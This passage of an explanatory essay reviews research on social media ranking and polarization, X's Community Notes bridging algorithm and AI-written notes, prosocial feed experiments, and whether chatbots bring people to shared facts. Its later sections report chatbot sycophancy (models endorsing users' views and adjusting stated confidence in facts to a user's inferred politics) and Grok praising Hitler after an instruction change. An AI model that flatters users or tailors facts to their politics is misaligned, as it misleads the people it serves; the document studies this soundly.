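| Piccardi and colleagues | fewer hostile posts on X | 727 | 7 days | 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party |
| Piccardi and colleagues | more hostile posts on X | 529 | 7 days | 2.48 degrees colder towards the other party |

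Differences in the amount of hostile content probably explain much of the contrast between Facebook and X. Piccardi and colleagues recruited people who saw a fair amount of politics on X, and about a tenth of the posts in their feeds met the definition of hostile. The extension pushed down an average of 85 such posts per person per day, though the median was 22. In the like-minded sources experiment, Facebook users saw about one fewer uncivil post a day.

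The two X experiments are harder to reconcile with each other. In Piccardi's experiment, people who saw 23% more hostile posts became colder towards the other party within a week. An earlier audit found that Twitter's own ranking raised the share of hostile political posts by about a fifth, yet seven weeks of the platform's ranking had no such effect in Gauthier's experiment. The posts inserted in Piccardi's experiment all matched the reader's politics, whereas X's ranking mixes in entertainment and posts from both sides, which may weaken the effect. Piccardi's result could also be partly due to chance, since its confidence interval comes close to zero.

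Policy views may be easier to change than feelings about a party. Someone can become more worried about immigration in seven weeks without liking Democrats any less. That would explain why Gauthier and colleagues found a change in opinions but not in affective polarization, though it doesn't account for the thermometer results.

Even the statistically insignificant effects look larger next to the long-run trend. Affective polarization in the United States has risen by an average of 0.021 SD a year since 1978, according to an estimate that Allcott and colleagues cite. At that rate, the 0.031 SD drop among people who left Facebook would undo about a year and a half of the increase. Piccardi and colleagues likewise equate their effects with 3 and 3.6 years of change, at a rate of about 0.7 degrees a year. But the long-run rise has lasted, whereas Piccardi and colleagues last surveyed participants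 the day after the experiment ended. Nobody knows whether the participants still felt warmer a month later, and a year of the same feed would not necessarily have 52 times the effect of a week.

Effects this small are easy to miss. Brady's *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* proposed giving 1,600 people one of three feeds on the platform Bluesky: a chronological one, one based on engagement, or one that mixed in posts from the other party and demoted toxic content. A reviewer objected that the design could detect only effects of about 0.10 standard deviations or more. An earlier experiment by the economist Ro'ee Levy, with 17,635 people, had found changes in affective polarization of 0.03 to 0.06 standard deviations, and the reviewer counted it among the experiments with larger effects.

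### Effects on everyone at once

All these experiments changed the feeds or accounts of a tiny share of users while everyone else carried on as before. If Y stands for one person's attitude, what they measured was

Y(new feed for this person, old feed for everyone else) − Y(old feed for everyone).

Anyone who wants to know what feeds have done to a country needs a different quantity:

Y(new feed for everyone) − Y(old feed for everyone).

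An experiment that changes one person's feed measures the full effect of feeds on that person only if other people's feeds don't affect them, which is unlikely. For example, a Polish party told Facebook that its posts had become mostly negative because of the 2018 ranking change. If the party's speeches and television appearances became harsher too, voters who had never used Facebook would have heard them. An experiment that paid some voters to leave Facebook would not detect the effect of those speeches, because it would be the same in both groups.

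Allcott and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that removing Facebook or Instagram altogether could change how people get information and what news outlets cover. The social psychologist Haidt (2022), in *Yes, Social Media Really is Undermining Democracy*, cites reports that Twitter and the workplace chat service Slack fed constant infighting at progressive organisations. An employee who stayed off Twitter would still have had to work amid the infighting. An essay on downes.ca argues more generally that democracy is a collective enterprise, like a market or a bureaucracy, so research on what social media does to individual citizens' knowledge mistakes symptoms for causes.

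Another limit of the experiments, which Nyhan and colleagues note, is that changing a feed for three months cannot show what years of Facebook use had already done. They found no difference, however, between long-standing and newer users.

Because of these gaps, the null results don't rule out wider harm from social media, but they aren't evidence of it either. Claims about effects on whole societies rest mostly on case studies and trends that have several possible causes. Arceneaux and colleagues suggest getting groups of friends to leave a platform together, which would capture some of the influence people have on one another, but not how politicians or news organisations might respond.

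### Did social media change opinions or reveal them?

The philosopher Dan Williams thinks the usual debate puts too much weight on algorithms. In *Is Social Media Destroying Democracy* (Public Seminar, 2025), he argues that social media mattered mainly because it removed gatekeepers. Print, radio and television gave more people access to information, but a small elite still decided what to publish. Social media let almost anyone publish and let audiences find views that editors had kept out.

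Williams argues that populist and conspiratorial ideas were popular long before feeds existed. He cites research by the political scientist Joseph Uscinski and others suggesting that belief in conspiracy theories is no more common now than in the past. He also cites Laurenz Guenther's finding that European members of parliament are far more liberal on cultural issues than their voters. The gap between the average member and the average voter is as large as the gap between conservative and socialist members. Williams argues that when social media made such views visible, people who held them learned how many others agreed, and politicians and online personalities found an audience they could organise. He accepts that algorithms make popular content worse, but thinks they get most of the blame for something that comes mainly from public demand. He also regards much of the populist right as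 a danger to democracy.

Several of the experimental results fit this account. Changes to Facebook's feed barely moved people's attitudes, as we would expect if most users already held the views they saw there. People who were shown fewer like-minded posts engaged more with the ones they still saw, which suggests they wanted such posts. On X, the ranked feed seems to have shifted mainly Republicans and independents, who were probably already more open to conservative messages.

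Other results count against the strong version, in which feeds merely reveal opinions. In Gauthier's experiment, both groups used a platform where anyone could post and users could follow whomever they liked. Only the ranking differed, yet it changed some people's views. Piccardi and colleagues likewise changed how people felt about the other party without changing who could post. These effects are small, so Williams could accept them and still be right that access matters more than ranking. But the experiments can't settle which matters more, because none restored gatekeepers.

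In the earlier audit, Twitter users did not prefer the political posts that the ranking chose for them, so it is also doubtful that ranking simply gives people what they want. *The Leviathan, the Hand, and the Maelstrom*, by arachnemag, treats social media and the smartphone as a new institution, which is compatible with their shaping what people want as well as serving it.

The feeds that Gauthier and colleagues collected suggest that ranking and the loss of gatekeepers are partly the same thing. News organisations accounted for about 27% of posts in participants' chronological feeds but only 11% in their ranked feeds. Participants had chosen to follow news outlets, and X's algorithm replaced many of the outlets' posts with posts from activists and entertainers.

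## Ranking and notes that reward agreement across party lines

Engagement-based ranking adds up predicted reactions, so a post can rise because one side loves it or because the other side argues with it. Bridging instead favours content that people who usually disagree both rate well. It also differs from ranking posts by what readers say they want, which tilted feeds towards the reader's own side when researchers tried it on Twitter posts in 2023. Large tests have applied bridging to the notes that correct posts on X and to the order of posts in whole feeds.

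### How Community Notes picks a note

X's Community Notes began in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch and reached the general public in October 2022. Volunteers write short notes, with sources, on posts they consider misleading. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and ordinary users see only the notes that score well enough.

At first a simple majority rule decided. According to Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, a note appeared if at least 84% of its raters found it helpful. People tended to approve notes from their own side and reject the rest, so a side that turned out in force could get its notes published. On 28 February 2022 the platform switched to a bridging algorithm, which *Birdwatch* (2022) sets out. The algorithm predicts each rating as

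predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

with "helpful" counting as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The overall mean, μ, reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful. The rater intercept, i_u, is how lenient one particular rater is. The note intercept, i_n, is how helpful people find one particular note after allowing for everything else. The two factors, f_u and f_n, place the rater and the note on a single line of opinion. If both are on the same side of zero, their product is positive and the predicted rating goes up. If they are on opposite sides, it goes down.

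The software places raters along a line without data on who is on the left or the right. It finds the values that best reproduce the ratings, so people who judge the same notes alike end up close together. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains that the line is whatever accounts for most of the disagreement among raters. On X, it closely matches left–right politics.

The software also penalises large values, and penalises intercepts five times as heavily as factors, according to *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026). When one camp likes a note and the other doesn't, a large factor therefore accounts for the ratings with a smaller penalty than a large intercept would. The note intercept picks up only the approval that viewpoints can't explain, so a high intercept means approval from both sides.

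X shows a note if its intercept is at least 0.40 and its factor is between −0.5 and 0.5. It labels a note not helpful if the intercept is −0.08 or below. Notes with intercepts between those two thresholds stay hidden as needing more ratings. Further models and filters can change the outcome.

In this invented example, μ is 0.3, all raters are equally lenient (i_u = 0), and left-leaning raters sit at −1 on the line and right-leaning raters at +1. Two notes each get 200 ratings, and each rating is either "helpful" or "not helpful". The calculation ignores the penalties, which matter little for notes with this many ratings.

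| | Partisan note | Bridging note |
|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" ratings from the left | 171 of 180 (95%) | 85 of 100 (85%) |
| "Helpful" ratings from the right | 1 of 20 (5%) | 75 of 100 (75%) |
| "Helpful" ratings overall | 86% | 80% |
| Note factor | −0.45 | −0.05 |
| Note intercept | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Old majority rule (84%) | shown | not shown |
| Bridging rule (0.40) | not shown | shown |

For the partisan note, the formula gives 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.45 = 0.95 for a left-leaning rater and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.45 = 0.05 for a right-leaning one, as in the table. Adding a thousand left-leaning raters would bring the note's overall approval close to 95% but leave its intercept at 0.20, because the intercept depends on the midpoint between the two camps' ratings, not the number of raters in each.

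### Sharing, trust and delay

People share a post much less once it carries a note. In *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024) counted reposts minute by minute for 237,677 posts on which someone had written a note. They compared posts whose notes appeared with similar posts whose notes stayed hidden. In the 12 hours after a note appeared, it cut reposts by 62% on average, with a cut of 39% in the first hour and 68% in the twelfth. It also roughly doubled the odds that the author deleted the post. Another study, which X's team cites, put the drop in reposts at 46%. Neither study assigned notes at random, but the two groups of posts in Chuai's study were spreading in the same way before the notes appeared.

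Most reposting happens before a note appears, however. The median note in this study appeared 18.1 hours after the post, while posts with visible notes got half the reposts of their first 36 hours within 6.25 hours. If the number of reposts still to come halved every 6.25 hours, about 13% would remain when the median note appeared, and preventing 62% of those would cut the total by roughly 8%. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) points out that the same team that found the large drop in reposts later found no effect of notes on engagement with misinformation. The rough 8% estimate helps explain this apparent contradiction.

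The evidence on trust is more favourable. In an experiment described in the same review, people across the political spectrum trusted notes more than bare labels saying that fact-checkers had checked the post. Only the notes gave reasons, so people may have been responding to the explanation more than to who wrote it. But notes can have unwelcome effects. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) cites research in which posts with notes drew angrier replies, and other research in which the accounts that published those posts gained followers.

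Most notes never appear. Chuai and colleagues found that X showed 10.1% of notes between late 2022 and mid-2024. Andreou and Sirivianos, who refitted the model to 213 million ratings, found a rate of 10.85% in June 2026 among notes with at least five ratings. Many notes fail because too few people rate them, since a note effectively needs about ten ratings to appear. X showed 7.8% of notes in Greek, which had a median of 19 ratings, against 37 for all notes. When the researchers adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek figure rose to 11.7%.

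Other companies have copied the system despite these limits. Meta began testing its own version in 2025 and dropped professional fact-checking in the United States, while TikTok and YouTube have introduced similar features. Meta's programme also requires agreement among people who usually disagree, according to *Facebook Community Notes*, a guide to its rules. The November 2026 midterms were the first nationwide American vote since the change. Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks* that notes appeared on politicians' posts, though some of the notes weren't fact-checks. Nearly all the research is on X, which publishes its scoring code and ratings.

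### Notes drafted by AI

Notes are slow and scarce partly because too few people write them. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting both people and LLMs write notes while only people rate them, and X opened the system to AI writers on those terms in September 2025. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), a study by the think tank R Street, counted 31,464 AI notes up to March 2026, or 7.4% of all notes. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on Community Notes and built an AI system called the Community Writer, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) that by June their system alone produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of the notes that X showed.

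The Community Writer takes candidate posts from lists that X compiles from users' behaviour, such as requests for a note or replies asking Grok whether a post is true. A model estimates which posts are likely to earn a note. Two versions of Grok then research the post and draft notes, and other models discard drafts that raters would probably reject. After submission, another model monitors the ratings and deletes notes that are doing poorly, sometimes after only three ratings. This saves raters' time, and the system's notes receive only 22% of all ratings.

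X now shows 86% more notes each day than before AI writers arrived. Miller and colleagues say that AI notes add to human ones, because no person had proposed a note on 42% of posts with a visible note. But they also suggest that people saw the AI note, liked it and decided not to write their own. If so, some AI notes replaced human notes that would have come later.

The best independent test of the quality of AI-written notes comes from *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026). Between November 2025 and January 2026, Li and Bakker's own AI writer submitted 1,614 notes to X. They compared these with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from ordinary contributors. On a scale from 0 to 1, politically neutral raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones, and left-leaning raters did much the same. Right-leaning raters scored the AI notes only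 about 0.01 higher. Raters tended to describe the AI notes as less opinionated and better sourced.

Even so, X showed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones. AI writers could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so on posts that had both kinds of note, two-thirds of the human notes came first. Human notes therefore collected more ratings, which raised their scores. When Li and Bakker rescored the notes using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, 0.21 to 0.18. The delay is less of a problem for X's later system, whose note came first 60% of the time when another writer also had a note on the post.

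Renée DiResta, who has studied election rumours for years, built an AI writer for the 2026 midterms and ran into a different problem (*I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, DiResta, 2026). State and local government websites often block automated visitors, so her bot could not read some of the most authoritative corrections and had to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to repeat them. Faster drafting doesn't help much until someone publishes the facts in a form a bot can read.

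### Re-ranking whole feeds

A bridging feed would change everything a person sees, not just one post as a note does. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) report the largest test so far in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They held a competition for ranking algorithms that might improve relations between political opponents, chose three entries and added two of their own. A browser extension intercepted people's feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X and sent the posts to a server, where AI models that classify text helped to reorder, remove or add posts.

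The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, a period that included a presidential election and an inauguration. Each of the 9,386 participants got one of the five rankers or, in the control group, the platforms' usual feeds. Everyone had the same half-second delay, so that slower loading could not explain any difference between groups.

| Ranker | What it changed | Effect on affective polarization |
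|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | moved up posts and comments that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning | lower, not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | did the same and moved down insults, moral outrage and similar content | −0.042 SD |
| Challenging Stereotypes | replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives defied expectations | lower, not significant |
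| Diverse Approval | replaced political posts with ones that an LLM predicted both parties' average supporters would value | lower, not significant |
| Add News | inserted news on the user's interests from 95 credible outlets of varied politics | −0.044 SD |
| All five together | | −0.027 SD |

The combined effect includes a drop of about 1.5 degrees in the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other, partly because people cooled towards their own side. Stray and colleagues estimate that the gap has grown by 0.6 degrees a year over the long run, so the drop equals about two and a half years of growth. In standard deviations, the drop is close to the one Allcott and colleagues found when people stopped using Facebook before the 2020 election (−0.031 SD), although the two studies measured polarization somewhat differently.

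The combined result is barely statistically significant. The researchers had planned to test ten main outcomes, and even if the rankers had affected none of them, the chance of at least one passing the usual threshold would be up to about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰, if the outcomes were independent). All five estimates are in the same direction, which is reassuring. The size of the effect is also plausible compared with the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues got by moving hostile posts down on X, and the roughly 1 degree in Ro'ee Levy's earlier experiment with news subscriptions.

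The study is better evidence for changing feeds than for bridging. Add News, which has the largest estimate, rewards reliable and varied sources rather than agreement. Diverse Approval is closest to the rule behind Community Notes, but its own effect was not significant. It may also have been a poor test of bridging, because it used LLM predictions of what each side would like instead of real ratings from both sides.

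On average, the rankers reduced the time people spent on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but increased it on X by 0.32 minutes. Diverse Approval was the only ranker that reduced time on X. The average increase on X suggests that its usual ranking doesn't even maximize the time people spend there, and that a platform could reduce hostility without necessarily losing business.

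People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (−0.038 SD on an index of good and bad experiences). The drop came mainly from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, which added posts from accounts people had not chosen to follow. The ranker that moved toxic posts down and constructive ones up reduced polarization without a significant drop on this index, so it looks like the most promising of the five.

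General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers found no effect on well-being, empathy between the parties, support for political violence or beliefs about the other side's support for it. People also did not know more about the news, even in the group whose feeds were up to 15% news. They felt less hostile without becoming better informed, so the two seem to be separate matters.

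### If everyone had the new ranking

Stray and colleagues expect the effect to be larger if a platform adopted such a ranking for all its users, partly because the extension worked only on computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones. Participants had to report doing at least 30% of their social media use on a computer. For someone at that minimum, including phones would roughly triple the exposure. If the effect grew in proportion, it would rise from 0.027 SD to about 0.09 SD, which is still small by the usual rule of thumb.

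Any further effect would have to come from other people changing too. Users who become less hostile may share fewer hostile posts with their friends. Politicians, journalists and other creators might also write differently if constructive posts reached more people. Like the earlier feed experiments, this one could not measure either effect. Running it for longer would probably not have helped, since people usually finish adjusting to a new ranking within about three months.

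The switch to bridging in Community Notes gives some idea of what happens when a rule changes for everyone. Bertani and colleagues compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors before and after the switch. Contributors became less divided into two opposing camps, including those who took part in both periods. But the share of negative interactions rose from 32% to 39%. The researchers suggest this is because new contributors have to show good judgement before they can write notes, and the easiest way to do so is to spot a flaw in someone else's note. The system was also growing at the time, so the new rule may not have caused all of these changes.

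Effects on a whole platform could also be smaller than hoped. Creators who learned to sound curious and compassionate could score well with a text classifier without being fairer to their opponents. People who disliked the new posts might move to another platform, especially the most partisan users, whom it is most important to reach. Nobody will know which of these effects is larger until a platform changes its ranking for whole regions or groups of friends at a time and compares the results.

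### Agreement is not the same as truth

Both sides can be wrong about the same thing, and one side can reject something true. In Community Notes, the rejection of true notes seems to be the larger problem. A study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines, which Miller and colleagues cite, found that 97% of those it examined were entirely accurate. The rule's main effect is to leave accurate notes unpublished on subjects where the parties disagree about the facts.

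Andreou and Sirivianos found that X showed 27% of notes about scams, which both sides dislike, but only 9% of those about COVID-19 and vaccines, 7% of those about elections or immigration, and 6% of those about Israel and Gaza. Some of the hidden notes no doubt deserved to be hidden. But DiResta describes how influencers in the 2026 Los Angeles mayoral election presented routine updates to the vote count as evidence of fraud. The Associated Press, the state's governor and law enforcement officials disputed the claim. Both people and AI systems wrote notes on it, but none got enough agreement to appear.

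This happened again on a larger scale before the November midterms. According to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026), NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, found no visible note on 93.1% of the false election posts it checked. A missing note may even mislead readers. Andreou and Sirivianos cite an experiment in which warnings on some false headlines made false headlines without warnings look more accurate.

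Raters disagree about more than politics. When Andreou and Sirivianos added a second line of opinion to the model, it predicted unseen ratings noticeably better. They interpret this line as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided left from right, X showed 72% of those that also divided raters little on the second line, but only 12% of those that divided them most. A note can therefore have support from both parties and still not be shown because people who distrust official sources reject it. Requiring agreement on both lines would hide even more notes, while accepting agreement on either would show more notes that many people reject.

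The objection is more basic for feeds, because four of the five rankers in Stray's experiment selected posts for tone, surprise or broad appeal rather than accuracy. A warm, thoughtful post containing a false claim could do well. AI note-writers have a milder version of this problem. X trains one of its Grok models on past ratings to write notes people will find helpful, and such notes are usually accurate but can be wrong.

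One alternative is to give more weight to raters who have proved reliable than to those who agree across party lines. Alimohammadi and colleagues, whose work Andreou and Sirivianos discuss, propose this because they think rewarding consensus pressures people with minority views to rate as the majority does. Someone would then have to decide which past ratings were correct, and on election fraud or vaccines, many of the people the notes are meant to reach would dispute that decision.

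## Why chatbots might bring people closer to the same facts

A chatbot answers within seconds and needs nobody's approval, while X shows a Community Note only when people who usually disagree with each other approve it. On 7 January 2026, an immigration officer shot and killed Renee Good in her car in Minneapolis. When the investor Paul Graham posted about the killing on X, Elon Musk's followers came to argue, and people in the replies asked Grok, the chatbot built by Musk's company, whether Good had been trying to run the officer over. Grok answered that she had not, and that the officer had no justification for using lethal force. Many people in the thread did not want that answer. Matthews, whose essay misdates the shooting to 2025, reports that Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini give similar answers.

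### Agreement on facts and agreement on opinions

Matthews sorts media by how they affect a population's picture of the world. Diverging media, such as the printing press and social media, give people more numerous and varied accounts of events. Converging media, such as network television, narrow the range. He counts chatbots as converging because they behave much the same way for everyone until a user gives them context.

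Dan Williams, a philosopher who blames social media's effects more on the loss of gatekeepers than on algorithms, built on this idea in *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*, an essay from March 2026. In a passage quoted in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (Roper, 2026), he calls LLMs "a technocratising force", meaning they shift influence from the general public back towards experts. He thinks they may be better at this than experts themselves, because a chatbot can address someone's particular reason for doubting a vaccine, doesn't get tired of questions and doesn't talk down to people.

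According to the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, Williams calls the thesis "highly speculative" and says it rests mainly on his own use of LLMs. He expects only a marginal effect, and thinks an immigration policy closer to what voters want would probably do more to reduce right-wing populism than any change in the media.

Other writers reached similar conclusions that spring. In an essay that Asia Times republished, the economics blogger Noah Smith hoped for a digital version of the CBS newsreader Walter Cronkite. Jerusalem Demsas, in The Argument's *Are you there Grok?*, called AI a centralizing technology because a handful of companies produce the answers. The data journalist John Burn-Murdoch added data from simulated conversations between chatbots and American voters in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, a Financial Times column from 28 March.

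These writers don't all predict the same kind of convergence. Matthews's main example is a factual question about what a video shows. Smith and Burn-Murdoch mostly discuss opinions, and expect chatbots to pull people towards the political centre. Two people can agree on how many immigrants arrived last year and still disagree about how many should come, so evidence that chatbots moderate people's politics would only indirectly support the hope that they help people agree on facts.

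### Why the answers might be alike

Smith's explanation is that chatbots learn from text by people of all political views. A chatbot therefore gives something closer to the country's average view than a Democrat would hear by talking politics mostly with other Democrats. Demsas's description of the training text suggests a different average. In a dataset used for models from Google and Meta, the largest sources were Google Patents, Wikipedia, the document-sharing site Scribd, The New York Times and the PLOS scientific journals. An average of that text would lean towards people who write for newspapers and journals, so it would resemble expert opinion more than the views of the "silent majority" Smith has in mind.

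Overlapping training text can't fully explain why chatbots give similar answers, because a model that has only learned to continue text can write in the voice of either party. Post-training determines which voice it uses. According to Demsas, companies train their models to follow mainstream expert opinion, hedge and avoid fringe positions. In 2025 xAI instructed its chatbot Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Within days Grok was praising Hitler, though its training text had presumably not changed. xAI then reversed many of the changes.

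Chatbots' answers seem most alike on established science. Skeptical Science's *Consensus machines* describes even Grok as surprisingly consistent on climate change, vaccines and evolution. It is less clear how alike the answers are on politics. Burn-Murdoch places Grok on the centre-right, but an analysis that Demsas cites found it slightly further left than Claude.

One system for all users produces shared answers only if people ask similar questions. One person may ask whether a tariff raised prices, while another asks for the best argument for tariffs. Demsas accepts that chatbots can make a strong case for almost any position, but replies that all the answers still come from a few companies and largely the same training text. That is a good point about who has power over information, but it doesn't help much with shared facts, since two people given opposite arguments don't have more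 in common just because the same company supplied both.

Kotran argues that chatbots are likely to be accurate for a commercial reason: AI companies build their models first for lawyers, bankers and other professionals who need correct answers, and everyone else benefits. Vox's *AI could reverse social media's worst consequence* (2026) also argues that AI companies, unlike social media companies, have an economic incentive to spread accurate information. This incentive is probably weaker outside professional work. A bank will notice if a chatbot misreads a contract, but it has little reason to care whether the same model flatters someone at home about their views on immigration.

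### Burn-Murdoch's simulation

Hvylya reports that Burn-Murdoch took 61 topics from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans' policy preferences and political beliefs, and had each chatbot discuss each topic several times with simulated users. The users were also LLMs. Half had no political background, and half had personas based on the beliefs of real Americans. He used YouGov data on which chatbots each party's supporters prefer to match users to chatbots, then compared the users' opinions before the conversations with estimates of their opinions afterwards.

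Every chatbot moved hardliners on both sides towards the centre. Grok pulled people towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek pulled them towards the centre-left by similar amounts. This was still true on average when the chatbots knew a user's politics. Burn-Murdoch also found that the chatbots almost never agreed with claims about rigged elections or a link between vaccines and autism, which are more common among people who post on social media than in the wider population.

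No real person changed their mind in this study. James Rosen-Birch, an organisational scientist writing in UnHerd (2026), explains that Burn-Murdoch estimated each user's later opinion with a weighted average:

new opinion = 0.8 × user's opinion + 0.2 × chatbot's answer

Under this formula, users' opinions move closer together whenever a chatbot gives them the same answer. Suppose opinions run from −10 on the left to 10 on the right, and the chatbot gives everyone the answer 2. A user at 8 moves to 6.8 and a user at −8 moves to −6, so the gap between them shrinks by 20%, from 16 to 12.8. Any other shared answer would also shrink the gap by 20%.

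A chatbot that partly echoes its users weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. Let e stand for how closely the answer follows the user's own opinion, from 0 for a chatbot that gives everyone the same answer to 1 for one that moves fully with the user. The spread of opinion is then multiplied by

0.8 + 0.2e.

At e = 0.5 the spread still falls by 10%, and at e = 1 it stays the same. It can grow only if e is above 1, when the chatbot's answers differ more than the users' own opinions do. The simulation therefore did find that the chatbots usually gave hardliners answers less extreme than their own views. But the formula assumes that people follow those answers, so it can't represent someone who reacts against a chatbot and becomes more extreme.

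Burn-Murdoch took the 20% weight from a large study of political persuasion by chatbots. Rosen-Birch objects that the study tested chatbots instructed to persuade people, so it doesn't justify assuming that everyone moves a fifth of the way towards whatever answer a chatbot gives.

The simulated users are another weak point. In *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) tested how well 18 LLMs could imitate respondents to the same election survey. The models did poorly on subgroups of the population, and small changes in wording severely affected their answers. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, the polling firm Verasight found that giving a model more information about real voters improved its imitation on some questions but worsened it on others. Real hardliners may word their questions differently from an LLM imitating them, and so get different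 answers.

What counts as extreme is also disputed. *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), a post on the left-wing blog From Arse to Elbow, argues that the survey questions accentuate differences between Democrats and Republicans, which puts Barack Obama roughly at the far-left end of the scale. If so, an apparent nudge away from the fringe may partly be a nudge away from ordinary Democratic views.

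### Answers that adapt to the user

Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, makes people less likely to converge on the same facts because different users want to hear different things. It comes partly from the same post-training that makes chatbots follow experts. Companies train models on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly.

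*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study in which sycophantic chatbots endorsed users' beliefs and opinions almost 50% more than other people did when judging the same situations. Users preferred these chatbots to less agreeable ones and trusted them more, but also became more convinced that they themselves were right and less willing to repair a quarrel. Cheng (2025) argues that reducing sycophancy will require dealing with the incentive this preference creates. Users may like a chatbot less if its company makes it more honest, which is the opposite of the commercial pressure Kotran describes.

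Much of this research concerns personal advice, but *AI Pandering* (2026) reports a test on political topics. LLMs with different political personas talked to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The personas never stated their ideology, so the chatbots had to infer it. In 60–90% of conversations, the chatbots moved towards the persona's initial view. They recommended different news sources and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts depending on the persona. The effect appeared quickly and was strongest with extreme personas.

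This doesn't necessarily contradict Burn-Murdoch's result. A chatbot can move towards a hardliner and still stop well short of the hardliner's position, which would be an e between 0 and 1 in the formula. Both studies also used simulated users. But the finding about confidence is a more direct problem for shared facts. If a chatbot tells one person that a vaccine is safe and another that it is probably safe, both have heard something close to expert opinion, but they may come away with different beliefs about the evidence.

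Matthews's main doubt is sycophancy. He suspects that serious cases involve a minority of users who have given a chatbot a lot of context, and that the prospect of paying damages will push companies to train sycophancy out of their chatbots. The effect appeared quickly in *AI Pandering*, which suggests that much less context may be enough. Memory could make sycophancy more common, because a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations has some context before the user types anything. Williams accepts that personalisation introduces real biases, but still expects chatbots to be more reliable than most of the sources people would otherwise use.

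Answers could also become less alike because people choose different models. Almost all LLMs have relied heavily on Wikipedia, according to the magazine Prospect. But Musk has launched Grokipedia, an altered copy meant to "purge out the propaganda", and Ruwiki is a pro-Russian copy. If companies began training models on rival encyclopedias, and people picked the model that suited their politics, chatbots would lose much of the shared training data that makes their answers similar now.

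### Tests with real people

The most relevant evidence on facts comes from Britain, where the government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimates that about one in eight voters consulted chatbots around the 2024 election. It also found that people learned about as much from looking up political issues with a chatbot as with a search engine. This is encouraging, but it means that someone who switches from a search engine to a chatbot gains little.

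*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compared how chatbot conversations and deliberative polls affect people's policy opinions. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefings, discusses proposals in small groups and questions competing experts. Researchers survey the participants before and after. The method has a good reputation because it changes minds through argument, and it often brings the parties closer together.

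The team took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls, on subjects including taxes, climate, voting and how chatbots should behave. They recruited 4,088 Americans online and assigned each to one of six LLMs. Three-quarters discussed a set of proposals, and a control group made up of the rest chatted about travel. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average.

Across the proposals, people's average opinions tended to move in the same direction as in the deliberative polls, except in the control group. The six models, which included Grok 4 and DeepSeek, did not differ significantly in their effects. This supports the idea that chatbots have similar influence, but the study had only about 40 people for each pairing of model and topic, so it could have missed modest differences.

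The spread of opinion did not narrow, however.

| Change on a scale from 0 to 10 | Deliberative polls | Chatbot conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of opinion (SD) | −0.13 | +0.10 to +0.11 |
| Gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican | −0.31 | +0.03, not significant |

The spread of opinions did not increase significantly more than in the control group (p = 0.07), so the experiment doesn't establish that chatbots push people's opinions further apart. But it shows no sign of the convergence that Burn-Murdoch predicted. If opinions on these questions had a standard deviation of about 3 points, which is only a guess, his formula would predict a fall of 0.6 points for chatbots that gave everyone the same answer, and 0.3 points for chatbots that gave answers halfway between that answer and each user's own view.

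Chatbots can move average opinion in the same direction as a deliberative poll does without bringing people closer together. If supporters and opponents of nuclear power both become one point more favourable after talking to a chatbot, the average rises by a point and the gap between them stays the same. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may be more sycophantic than the political opponents people meet in a deliberative poll, though they did not test this. The study also measured opinions rather than knowledge, so participants might have learned many of the same facts and still disagreed about what to do.

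In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) analysed millions of comments posted in Reddit's largest political forum before and after the release of ChatGPT, rather than running an experiment. They scored each comment as liberal or conservative by comparing its words and phrases with those each party used in Congress in 2021.

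After the release, liberal users' comments became more liberal and conservative users' comments more conservative, enough to move the median user on either side into the most extreme 30% of that side. But the comments also became less hostile, with toxicity falling enough to move a median comment to about the bottom 20%.

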